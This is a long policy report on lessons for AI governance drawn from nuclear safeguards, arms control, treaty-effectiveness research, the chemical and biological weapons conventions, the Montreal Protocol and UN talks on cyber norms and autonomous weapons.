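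These checks, called safeguards, resemble an audit. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the operators' records. For plutonium ready for use in a weapon, the IAEA aims to detect within a month the loss of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb. If a government breaks its agreement, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can report it to the Security Council. Otherwise, the agency can do little more than withdraw its help and suspend the country's membership.

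Safeguards became nearly universal through the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Its terms are unequal. It recognises only five countries as nuclear-weapon states, because only they had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. These five must not help others acquire nuclear weapons and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards, but keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

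In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to a disarmament committee in Geneva, and the General Assembly endorsed a final text the next year. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The UN helped turn the two rivals' understanding into rules that most other governments would accept, but it did not have to reconcile them.

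The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably changed what states do. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, but only nine have them today. About 190 states have joined the treaty, including South Africa, which dismantled its six bombs before joining. Other causes mattered too. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build bombs, and Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their efforts. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three built weapons.

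### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared sites during the 1980s. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were secretly working on uranium enrichment, some of it in the same complex the inspectors visited. The inspectors were checking whether the declared material was still in place and had little opportunity to look for anything else.

The extent of the programme became clear only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council then ordered Iraq to give up the programme, and inspectors with much wider powers dismantled it with the Council's backing. The Council could do this because Iraq had just lost a war and no permanent member was willing to protect it.

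In response to the failure in Iraq, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997 to help inspectors find undeclared work. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and its manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors may visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and can swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but a government can still refuse one.

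Good inspections do not guarantee that powerful states will act on the results. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks, and they later found no active programme either.

North Korea shows the opposite weakness. Inspectors detected a violation, but the Council failed to correct it. In 1992 they analysed samples from the Yongbyon nuclear complex and found signs that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection the next year and threatened to leave the NPT. The Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no penalty. A deal with Washington froze plutonium production at Yongbyon from 1994 to 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty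 in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Council imposed sanctions after the test, but North Korea has kept its weapons.

### Arms control between the superpowers

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals mainly by bargaining with each other outside the UN. They began formal talks in 1969, when the Soviet Union was approaching parity in long-range missiles. Wu considers this timing typical because Soviet governments disliked negotiating from an inferior position. The first agreements, signed in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers and restricted missile defences.

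Satellites made this possible without inspectors on the ground. Each side could count the other's missile silos from orbit, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. In 1983 American analysts studying satellite images found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that violated the treaty on missile defences. The Soviet government denied the violation for years but admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

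Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, and the 1972 agreements did not limit their number. Both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, and Summerscales puts worldwide production by the mid-1980s at well over 50,000 weapons. A 1987 treaty introduced regular on-site inspections, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. By 2005, according to Williams, the world total had fallen to 27,000 weapons. The end of the Cold War was a major cause of that fall, but treaties let each side confirm that the other was making its promised cuts.

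These agreements lasted only as long as both governments wanted them. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### Which lessons carry over to AI?

A country that is behind has little reason to accept rules that would keep it there. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues draw this lesson from the Baruch Plan. If the United States asked China to disclose all its computing clusters while American companies kept training larger models, it would repeat Baruch's mistake.

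American officials could also repeat Groves's mistake of overestimating their country's lead. Soviet spies got important secrets out of Los Alamos, and Hatz cites Toby Ord's conclusion that key ideas in AI would leak even from laboratories with similar security.

The later nuclear agreements give less reason for optimism about when rivals might agree on AI. They came when the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal and each could destroy the other. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point at which more AI capability stops being useful. Two countries with equally good models might therefore still race to build the next one.

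AI is also harder to control physically. Each bomb needs its own plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is difficult to make and gives off radiation that helps inspectors find it. AI chips emit no such signal, and most of them do ordinary commercial work. After training, a company can easily copy a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training did. Monitoring chips might therefore reveal a large training project in progress, but it could not bring back a model after someone had copied and released it.

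Some of the works Hatz reviews are more hopeful. Sastry and colleagues point out that only a few companies make advanced chips, which gives governments a place to apply controls. Mauricio Baker argues that checks on hardware could make AI verification no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already solved. This approach depends on advanced chips remaining scarce and necessary, and the planners of 1946 made a similar assumption about uranium.

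Governments ran the early atomic programmes, but companies build most frontier AI. This need not prevent inspection. Private companies run most of Japan's nuclear power stations, and the IAEA can inspect them because Japanese law requires the operators to cooperate. Without a similar law for AI, a government that promised inspectors access to its companies' laboratories might be unable to provide it.

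AI has not caused a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima, and this may make agreement harder, since governments still disagree about how serious the risks are. But the destruction of two cities did not produce an agreement in 1946, so a shared sense of danger is not enough.

Speed may be the most important difference. The IAEA began work 12 years after Hiroshima, and the NPT took effect 13 years after that. The Additional Protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq. If AI supercomputers kept doubling in performance every nine months, the leading ones would become about 250 times as powerful in six years. Baruch's plan called for constantly re-examining the line between dangerous and safe activities. An AI agreement would need to let its members redraw that line within months, without waiting for every national parliament to ratify an amendment.

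## What does the record of other treaties show about which agreements work?

Nuclear agreements are few, and each arose from unusual circumstances. Governments have made more than 250,000 treaties on other subjects, and researchers have measured the effects of some of them. Many of those treaties changed little, although the evidence is much better for trade than for weapons.

### What 224 studies found

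In a 2022 review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues examined 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries, and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality studies. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, according to Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The team found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security.

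The review began as a project on health, and Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) set out its method in advance in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. They searched databases of published research and dissertations in any language, and two people screened each title. A study qualified if it quantified a treaty's effect on health or its social causes, defined broadly to include armed conflict, trade, poverty and the environment. They expected no randomised trials, since nobody can randomly assign countries to treaties. The studies therefore mostly compare states that chose to join a treaty with states that did not, or the same states before and after joining.

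Such comparisons can give odd results. Child labour rose with membership of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and fell with membership of GATT, the trade agreement. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. Child labour trends may also have already differed between the countries joining each treaty. Independent research supports the result for trade. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* combined 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and found that GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), had increased trade on average, though the estimates varied widely.

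The team compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement, through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. This suggests that AI proposals relying only on reporting and independent assessment may not work. Similarly, in the repeated game between two rivals, better detection deters cheating only if the cheater then loses something. But oversight under many human rights treaties consists of a committee reading governments' own reports, which is far weaker than inspection with a right of entry.

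Some of the review's findings are discouraging for the UN. Treaties negotiated through economic organisations had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. Effects also tended to shrink as more countries took part in the talks, perhaps because negotiators weakened the text until everyone could accept it. Neither result isolates the UN's own influence. For example, economic organisations mostly produce economic treaties, which were the type that worked best.

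This evidence is weak guidance on security. The review excluded agreements between two countries, including the American-Soviet treaties that removed thousands of missiles. Its result on enforcement combines five policy areas, and treaties on human rights or the environment may account for much of it. The effects of a weapons ban are also hard to measure, because its benefit is attacks that never happen and a state that cheats in secret looks like one that complies. Nearly every state has joined the main bans on biological and chemical weapons, which leaves few non-members for comparison.

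Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may change governments more than the legal process that follows. However, the same pattern would also appear if governments signed treaties after they had already decided to change, and the treaty itself added nothing. If Poirier and Hoffman are right, even treaties that stall after signature may do some good. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, reviewed 128 arms control agreements and found that the Arms Trade Treaty has the most states that have signed but not ratified it, at 33.

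### Do states only sign what they already meant to do?

States may comply with a treaty because they agreed only to what they would find easy. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates this problem with a story about school orchestras. One district cuts rehearsals by 75%. A school board member finds few mistakes at concerts there or in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the under-rehearsed orchestra may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. States also choose their commitments, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

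A high compliance rate therefore means little unless we know how much the treaty required. Downs and colleagues call this the treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They model two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5% cut holds if a cheater faces two rounds of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

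Cold War arms control partly fits this account. The second agreement on strategic arms, signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%, which was close to what both sides had planned. Later treaties made real cuts, but the Soviet system soon collapsed, and nobody knows how many weapons it would have kept without the treaties.

In trade, deeper commitments came with stronger enforcement. Under GATT, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling. Since the WTO replaced it in 1995, a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Even this system depended on its most powerful member. In 2019 the United States disabled the WTO's appeals body by blocking new judges, so a losing government can now leave a case unresolved by appealing.

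Downs and colleagues were arguing against the managerial school, a group of lawyers and political scientists who believe that most breaches call for help and discussion rather than punishment. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) accept that states sign treaties that suit their interests, but add that those interests change during the talks. American agencies bargain with one another for months before their government takes a position, and the officials involved may later have to run the agreement. Once a treaty is in force, following it becomes routine, and an official who wants to break it has to persuade other officials.

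Chayes and Chayes think states usually fail to comply with treaties because the wording is vague, they lack money or expertise, or large changes take time. Governments rarely use sanctions, which are costly and hard to organise. A treaty can also survive some violations, much as a speed limit works even though police ignore drivers slightly over it. The United States never seriously considered leaving the missile defence treaty over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, because the radar did not threaten the central bargain that neither side would build a national missile defence.

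They also doubt that anyone can measure compliance in general, because a researcher would have to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. This is a fair point against confident statistical claims, but it also weakens the managerial school's own claim that states usually comply.

The naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington in 1922 is hard to reconcile with the managerial view, because neither poverty nor vague wording explains the violations. Japan broke the treaty's limits systematically and often in secret, and Italy and the United States also built ships over the weight limits. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew about.

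Statistical work has not settled how much of a treaty's apparent effect comes from selection. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied International Monetary Fund members' promise not to restrict ordinary international payments and concluded that much of its apparent effect reflected differences between countries before they signed. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins compared signatories with otherwise similar countries and still found an effect.

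The right approach to compliance probably depends on how much a state would gain by cheating. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a common definition of an AI incident, neither would gain much by ignoring it, and their experts could sort out most lapses. A promise to stop training larger models would demand much more of both governments, and technical assistance would not deter one that expected a lasting advantage from breaking it.

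### Three agreements compared

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, all have nearly universal membership. They differ greatly in how they deal with a member that cheats.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is banned** | Developing, making or keeping germs and toxins without a peaceful purpose | Developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons | Producing and consuming listed chemicals after set dates |
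| **Who checks** | No inspectorate; members can complain to the Security Council | International inspectors | Governments report data, which a secretariat and a committee review |
| **What a violator loses** | Nothing automatic | Voting and other rights, after a vote of the members | Possibly aid and trade in the listed chemicals |
| **Who pays** | Members share the cost of meetings and a very small staff | Members fund the inspectorate; owners of weapons pay to destroy them | Richer members cover poorer members' extra costs |

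### Biological weapons

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, three years before it signed the convention banning them. Its later compliance is a good example of the selection problem, because the treaty required something the country had already done.

The Soviet Union signed too, and was one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the treaty. Soon afterwards it expanded its biological weapons programme behind a network of nominally civilian institutes called Biopreparat, and tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

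The Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate that could have demanded entry to Sverdlovsk. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Russia used this procedure in 2022 to accuse the United States of military biological work in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained. Even an honest accuser or defendant cannot expect the Council to settle such a case in a way that rivals will believe.

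Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to fill this gap. The draft would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and created an organisation to visit them and investigate suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected it. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats, since a weapons programme can look much like vaccine research, and that visits would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. Several other governments also had objections, but the American decision ended the talks because they required consensus, which meant any participating state could block a text by formally objecting.

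The American argument had some merit. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but a small sample of a germ can grow into a dangerous quantity within days, and the same equipment serves both medicine and weapons. The protocol's supporters did not expect certainty, but they hoped that declarations and visits would make it harder to hide a secret programme as large as the Soviet one had been.

In a speech to the General Assembly in September 2025, President Trump promised an international effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", and said he hoped the UN would play a constructive part. He did not explain in the speech what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen after it raised an alarm. Software might find suspicious patterns in purchases, publications or satellite images, but inspectors would still need the right to visit suspected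 laboratories.

The convention's members have shown little sign of agreeing on such powers. They set up a working group on compliance and verification in 2022, but it too works by consensus. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal analysis published in April 2026, considers the much smaller step of requiring companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen orders. It argues that the convention and an existing Security Council resolution already provide the legal basis and need only clarification. Even so, it says consensus on new or expanded obligations will probably be difficult in the present political climate.

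### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, unlike the biological one, has a body that carries out inspections. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to weapons sites and ordinary chemical plants. Any member can also request a short-notice "challenge" inspection of another member, which has no right to refuse, though no member has ever requested one. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, which gives industries in those countries a reason to want their governments to join.

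By July 2023 the eight states that declared stockpiles had destroyed all of them, more than 72,000 tonnes, under the OPCW's supervision. Selection also explains part of this success, since Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, eight years before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. But inspectors let each state see that the others were destroying their weapons, which a national decision could not have done.

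Negotiators found it easier to demand intrusive inspections than to accept them. Chayes and Chayes note that the United States had long insisted on such inspections in arms control, but backed away once the Soviet Union agreed to nearly unlimited inspections in 1987. The United States also backed away in the chemical weapons talks.

Syria tested the system because its government wanted to keep its chemical weapons. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States, though rivals, then agreed on a plan for Syria to join the convention and give up its arsenal. The Security Council endorsed the plan, and within a year Syria had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The UN and the OPCW carried out the plan during a civil war. Neither organization could probably have done this alone, and Syria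 probably would not have agreed without the threat of force.

Syria had not declared everything, however, and its forces went on using chlorine and sarin. The Council had said in 2013 that it would impose measures if Syria broke the agreement. When Western governments proposed sanctions in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW found that Syrian forces had carried out several of the attacks, including one with sarin in April 2017. That November, Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

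The convention's members could still act because they can decide by a two-thirds majority. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. The suspension came after the attacks and mattered little to a government fighting for survival, but the investigations created an official record that Russia could dispute but not prevent. Inspectors gained much better access only after rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024, when the OPCW was still concerned about more than 100 sites.

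### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol grew out of a 1985 framework convention that committed governments only to cooperate on research and exchange information. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* describes how, as the science became clearer, 24 countries negotiated the protocol in 1987 to reduce chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were damaging the ozone layer. They first agreed to halve consumption by 2000, and in 1990 they decided to end it. Every UN member eventually joined. Developed countries largely stopped using CFCs by the mid-1990s, and the rest of the world followed by 2010.

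Members of the Montreal Protocol could not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. As membership grew, staying out meant losing most of the market. Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply, as well as help from a fund that has since approved more than $4 billion.

Early experience supported the managerial school. Chayes and Chayes report that four years after signing, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of CFCs. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without assistance. The members provided expert help, and reporting improved. Russia's case involved pressure as well as help. When it could not meet its deadline in the mid-1990s, the other members restricted its exports of the chemicals while donors paid to close its factories. The factories stopped making CFCs in 2000.

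Downs and colleagues suspected that the protocol was shallow. They noted that most of the early reductions came before governments ratified it, and cited economists who thought producers would have made them anyway. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* notes that some researchers also class ozone as an easy problem for the European Community, whose members wanted much the same thing. Only a limited number of companies made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. This criticism is stronger for the first cuts in rich countries than for later ones. Without the fund and the trade restrictions, India and China would have had much less reason to give up cheap refrigerants.

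The Montreal Protocol has no international inspectors, but outside scientists detected its most serious known breach. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

### Conditions for an agreement that works

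These cases suggest six conditions. They rest on a small number of agreements, so they are informed judgements rather than statistical laws.

1. Outsiders can recognise a breach. From 1954 governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, where nobody was watching, and discharges far exceeded the limit. In 1978 they began to require separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can see in port. Downs and colleagues report that compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive.

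2. Inspectors can investigate and report without the consent of the suspected state or its friends. The two-thirds rule let the OPCW name Syria as a violator, while the consensus rule left the biological convention without inspectors at all.

3. Cheating brings a prompt loss that other members can impose themselves. Ports could detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, at a cost to its owner of about $20,000 a day, and no international body had to vote first. Penalties that depend on the Security Council fail whenever a permanent member protects the violator.

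4. States that are willing but unable to comply get money and expertise. This does little about deliberate cheating, but it keeps ordinary failures from looking like bad faith.

5. Members can tighten the rules without starting again. A two-thirds majority under the Montreal Protocol can speed up the phase-out of chemicals already on its list, and the change binds every member without a new round of ratification.

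6. The strongest states want the result more than they want the freedom to cheat. Their interests can change, as they did when companies found substitutes for CFCs, and money or trade can tip a government that is undecided.

The sixth condition matters most for AI. Inspections and penalties helped hold states to agreements that the major powers already favoured, and the threat of force made a weaker state accept one. None of these three treaties made a great power give up a weapon it was determined to keep.

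## What happened when the UN set norms for cyber operations and autonomous weapons?

The UN's talks on cyber operations and autonomous weapons are its closest precedents for AI, because cyber weapons are software and so is much of what makes a weapon autonomous. Inspectors can count missiles and take samples at a chemical plant, but software is harder to inspect. The same code can serve civilian and military purposes, satellites cannot photograph it, and its owner can change it overnight. All UN members agreed on rules for cyber operations, but the rules are voluntary. Most governments wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, but after more than twelve years of talks, states have yet to agree to negotiate one.

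### How rivals agreed on eleven cyber norms

Russia brought information security to the General Assembly in 1998 and argued for a treaty. The United States, which had the strongest cyber forces, thought existing law was enough. From 2004 the Assembly gave the subject to small groups of government experts, and each group could report only if all its members agreed. The first group, in 2004–05, could not agree. The second recommended more talks about norms in 2010, and another group concluded in 2013 that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to what states do with computers.

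In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven cyber norms. Under several of them, states should help each other by answering requests for assistance, exchanging information about criminal and terrorist attacks, and reporting software flaws responsibly. Under others, states should not damage critical infrastructure, harm the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents in other countries, or let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. The norms are voluntary, and no inspectorate checks whether states follow them. In December 2015 the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by them.

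The next group, with 25 members, failed in 2017. The United States and its allies wanted the report to explain how the right of self-defence and the laws of war apply to cyber operations, and when a victim may take countermeasures. Cuba's expert objected that this would legitimise military action in cyberspace, and Russia and China reportedly objected on similar grounds. The group could not publish a report without consensus, even on the points its members agreed on.

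In 2018 the process split in two when the General Assembly approved both a Russian proposal for a working group open to every UN member, by 119 votes to 46, and an American proposal for another group of 25 experts, by 138 to 12. At least 64 governments must have voted for both. The two groups reported in 2021 and both endorsed the eleven norms of 2015, though they could easily have produced competing sets. Every UN member had now accepted the norms, and the experts added explanations of what each one requires. That autumn the United States and Russia jointly sponsored a resolution welcoming the results.

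A second working group met from 2021 to 2025. It adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025, even though Russia had begun its full-scale invasion of Ukraine during those years. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that "a UN process can deliver results when there is constructive engagement".

The main result was a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which replaces a series of temporary groups. It has a yearly plenary session, one working group on specific security problems and another on helping poorer countries build their defences. It takes decisions by consensus, and members will review its work every five years. Its founding terms required it to organise itself by March 2026 and begin substantive work that year, so it has had little time to affect what states do.

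Agreement was possible partly because no government had to give up a cyber weapon or admit an inspector. The main dispute also remains unresolved, since Russia still wants a binding treaty and the United States and most of its allies do not. Western governments suspect that Russia would use a treaty on "information security" to justify controlling what people say online. But Russia has been among the firmest opponents of binding rules on autonomous weapons, so it has no general preference for treaties over voluntary norms.

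### Two norms and what states did afterwards

Under the norm on critical infrastructure, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages such infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. Each state decides which of its own infrastructure is critical. The norm leaves a large gap because it covers only activity that violates international law, and an army at war may lawfully attack some power stations and communications networks.

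The General Assembly endorsed the norms on 23 December 2015. On the same day, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with that attack and with NotPetya, a destructive program released in 2017. NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. Russia denied responsibility for both attacks.

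About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia. Ukrainian forces used the network, so Moscow could have called it a military target, but the attack also cut remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

Other powers have also tested the norm. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had hidden in American energy, water and transport networks, in some cases for at least five years, apparently to prepare to disrupt those networks in a crisis. China denied it. The hackers had not damaged anything, so their conduct may fall outside the wording of the norm, although it is the sort of preparation rivals fear most. In January 2026 much of Caracas lost power as American forces seized Venezuela's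 president. President Trump credited "a certain expertise that we have", and press reports described a cyber operation against the power supply.

Under the norm on territory, which concerns attacks by private groups, a state should not knowingly allow anyone to use its territory for internationally wrongful acts carried out with computers. The experts explained in 2021 that a government need not monitor everything on its networks, but should take reasonable steps, within its means, to stop a harmful operation coming from its territory if another government reports it. This norm is especially relevant to AI because a company or criminal group could do serious harm without orders from its government.

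The norms were tested in May 2021, the same month the experts finished, when a ransomware gang that American officials believed was operating from Russia forced the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American east coast. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that it had some responsibility to deal with the gang. At a summit in June, he gave President Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that should be off limits and warned that the United States would respond to attacks.

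In January 2022 Russia arrested 14 alleged members of REvil, another ransomware gang, and said it was acting on information from the United States. This is the sort of cooperation the norm describes, but it came after months of direct American pressure and ended when Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later. Biden could refer to the norm as an agreed standard, but the bilateral pressure probably did more to bring about the arrests.

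The evidence from China is similarly hard to interpret. In September 2015, under threat of American sanctions, President Xi agreed with President Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security firm FireEye later found a steep fall in Chinese hacking of companies, but the fall had begun about a year before the agreement. American indictments of Chinese officers and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces may explain part of the decline.

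### The directory of contact points

The second working group also produced a confidence-building measure, a worldwide directory of people to call during a cyber incident. Members agreed on it in 2023, and the UN opened it in May 2024. Each government may list a diplomat and a technical official. If servers in Brazil were attacking a Kenyan bank, for example, Kenyan officials could find the right person in Brasília without going through an embassy first. UN staff maintain the list and regularly send test messages to check that the contacts answer.

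More than 110 governments had named contacts for the directory by early 2025, and the UN has run an exercise in using it. Governments keep their messages private, so outsiders cannot tell how often they have used the directory for real incidents. No major powers are publicly known to have used it in a crisis with each other.

Rivals already had direct lines for that purpose. The United States and Russia set one up for cyber incidents in 2013, and the Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The message arrived, but the two governments already disagreed about what Russia had done. The UN directory is more useful to the many governments that have no such line. An AI version could help a small country whose hospitals found a foreign AI agent in their computers, even if the United States and China relied on their own channel.

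### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively harmful. The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. The parties add rules on particular weapons through separate protocols and decide by consensus.

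The consensus rule does not always prevent a ban. In 1995 the same parties prohibited lasers designed to blind people, without creating an inspectorate, and states have largely kept to the ban. But the Pentagon had renounced such lasers a few weeks earlier, and no army depended on them. Drones, by contrast, have become central to the war in Ukraine, and their makers are adding more autonomy.

The early talks produced broad principles. According to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in the *SIPRI Yearbook*, the parties agree that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Support has also grown for banning autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and limiting the others, though states disagree about which weapons belong in which group.

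In 2023, as Bruun and colleagues describe, the parties gave a group of experts three years to agree by consensus on the main elements of a possible agreement, "without prejudging its nature". The experts could therefore discuss what the rules should contain without deciding whether anyone would have to obey them. This wording kept opponents of a treaty in the talks and postponed the main dispute until the end of 2026.

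Delegates argued over how to define the weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted the text to cover only "lethal" weapons. Most other states objected that this could exempt a machine that wounds people or destroys buildings. India, Japan and Singapore wanted a weapon to count as autonomous only if it identifies, selects and engages targets, because a looser definition might cover ordinary guided missiles. Other states thought selecting a target already includes identifying it. Bruun and colleagues point out that these apparently technical disputes were about which of the states' own weapons the rules might cover.

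Delegates also disagreed about how much control a human must have over a weapon. By 2025 most supported "context-appropriate human control and judgment", a phrase from the Dutch chair that lets the required control vary with the situation. An operator might properly supervise a missile defence system on a ship at sea less closely than an armed drone over a city. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross held that existing law requires such control. The United States replied that control and judgment help an army comply with the law but are not legal requirements. On this view, an army could do without them as long as its attacks met the rules of war.

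### The American and Russian positions

The American case against a treaty is that the law of war already covers these weapons. That law bars commanders from attacking civilians or causing excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. American officials have also argued for years that autonomy can make strikes more accurate. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that Washington prefers something closer to guidelines, and that Russia, India and Turkey support this position. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American stance had hardened over the previous six months.

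Supporters of a treaty answer that the general rules do not settle the difficult cases. If a drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, its commander may have expected it to work, its programmer may have met the specification, and existing law may not make clear who is responsible for the deaths. A specific rule could require testing, limit where a system may operate, or require a person to approve each target.

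Compliance with a treaty would also be hard to verify. A single software setting may determine whether a drone needs an operator's approval before firing, and the drone's owner could change that setting after an inspection. This gives a government that distrusts its rivals a reason to keep the same option for itself, as in the repeated game with weak monitoring.

In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a text for the convention's parties to consider. Most delegations had supported an earlier draft, but the United States and Russia pressed for late cuts. Each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed session on the last day, and smaller delegations struggled to follow the changes, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised by Tan (2026) for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The two countries succeeded in removing requirements that systems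 behave predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that a human review targets chosen by AI before a strike.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contained several provisions similar to those American diplomats helped delete. American forces had worked under these comparable rules for three years when President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026. This suggests that Washington was less worried about meeting the standard than about losing the freedom to change it. That is a serious problem for AI agreements, because a government may refuse to promise other countries something it already does.

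### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for an agreement, and in a video message he urged the delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations.

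*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal changed during the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he blames the two powers for the result, but his draft-by-draft account shows in detail how the consensus rule works.
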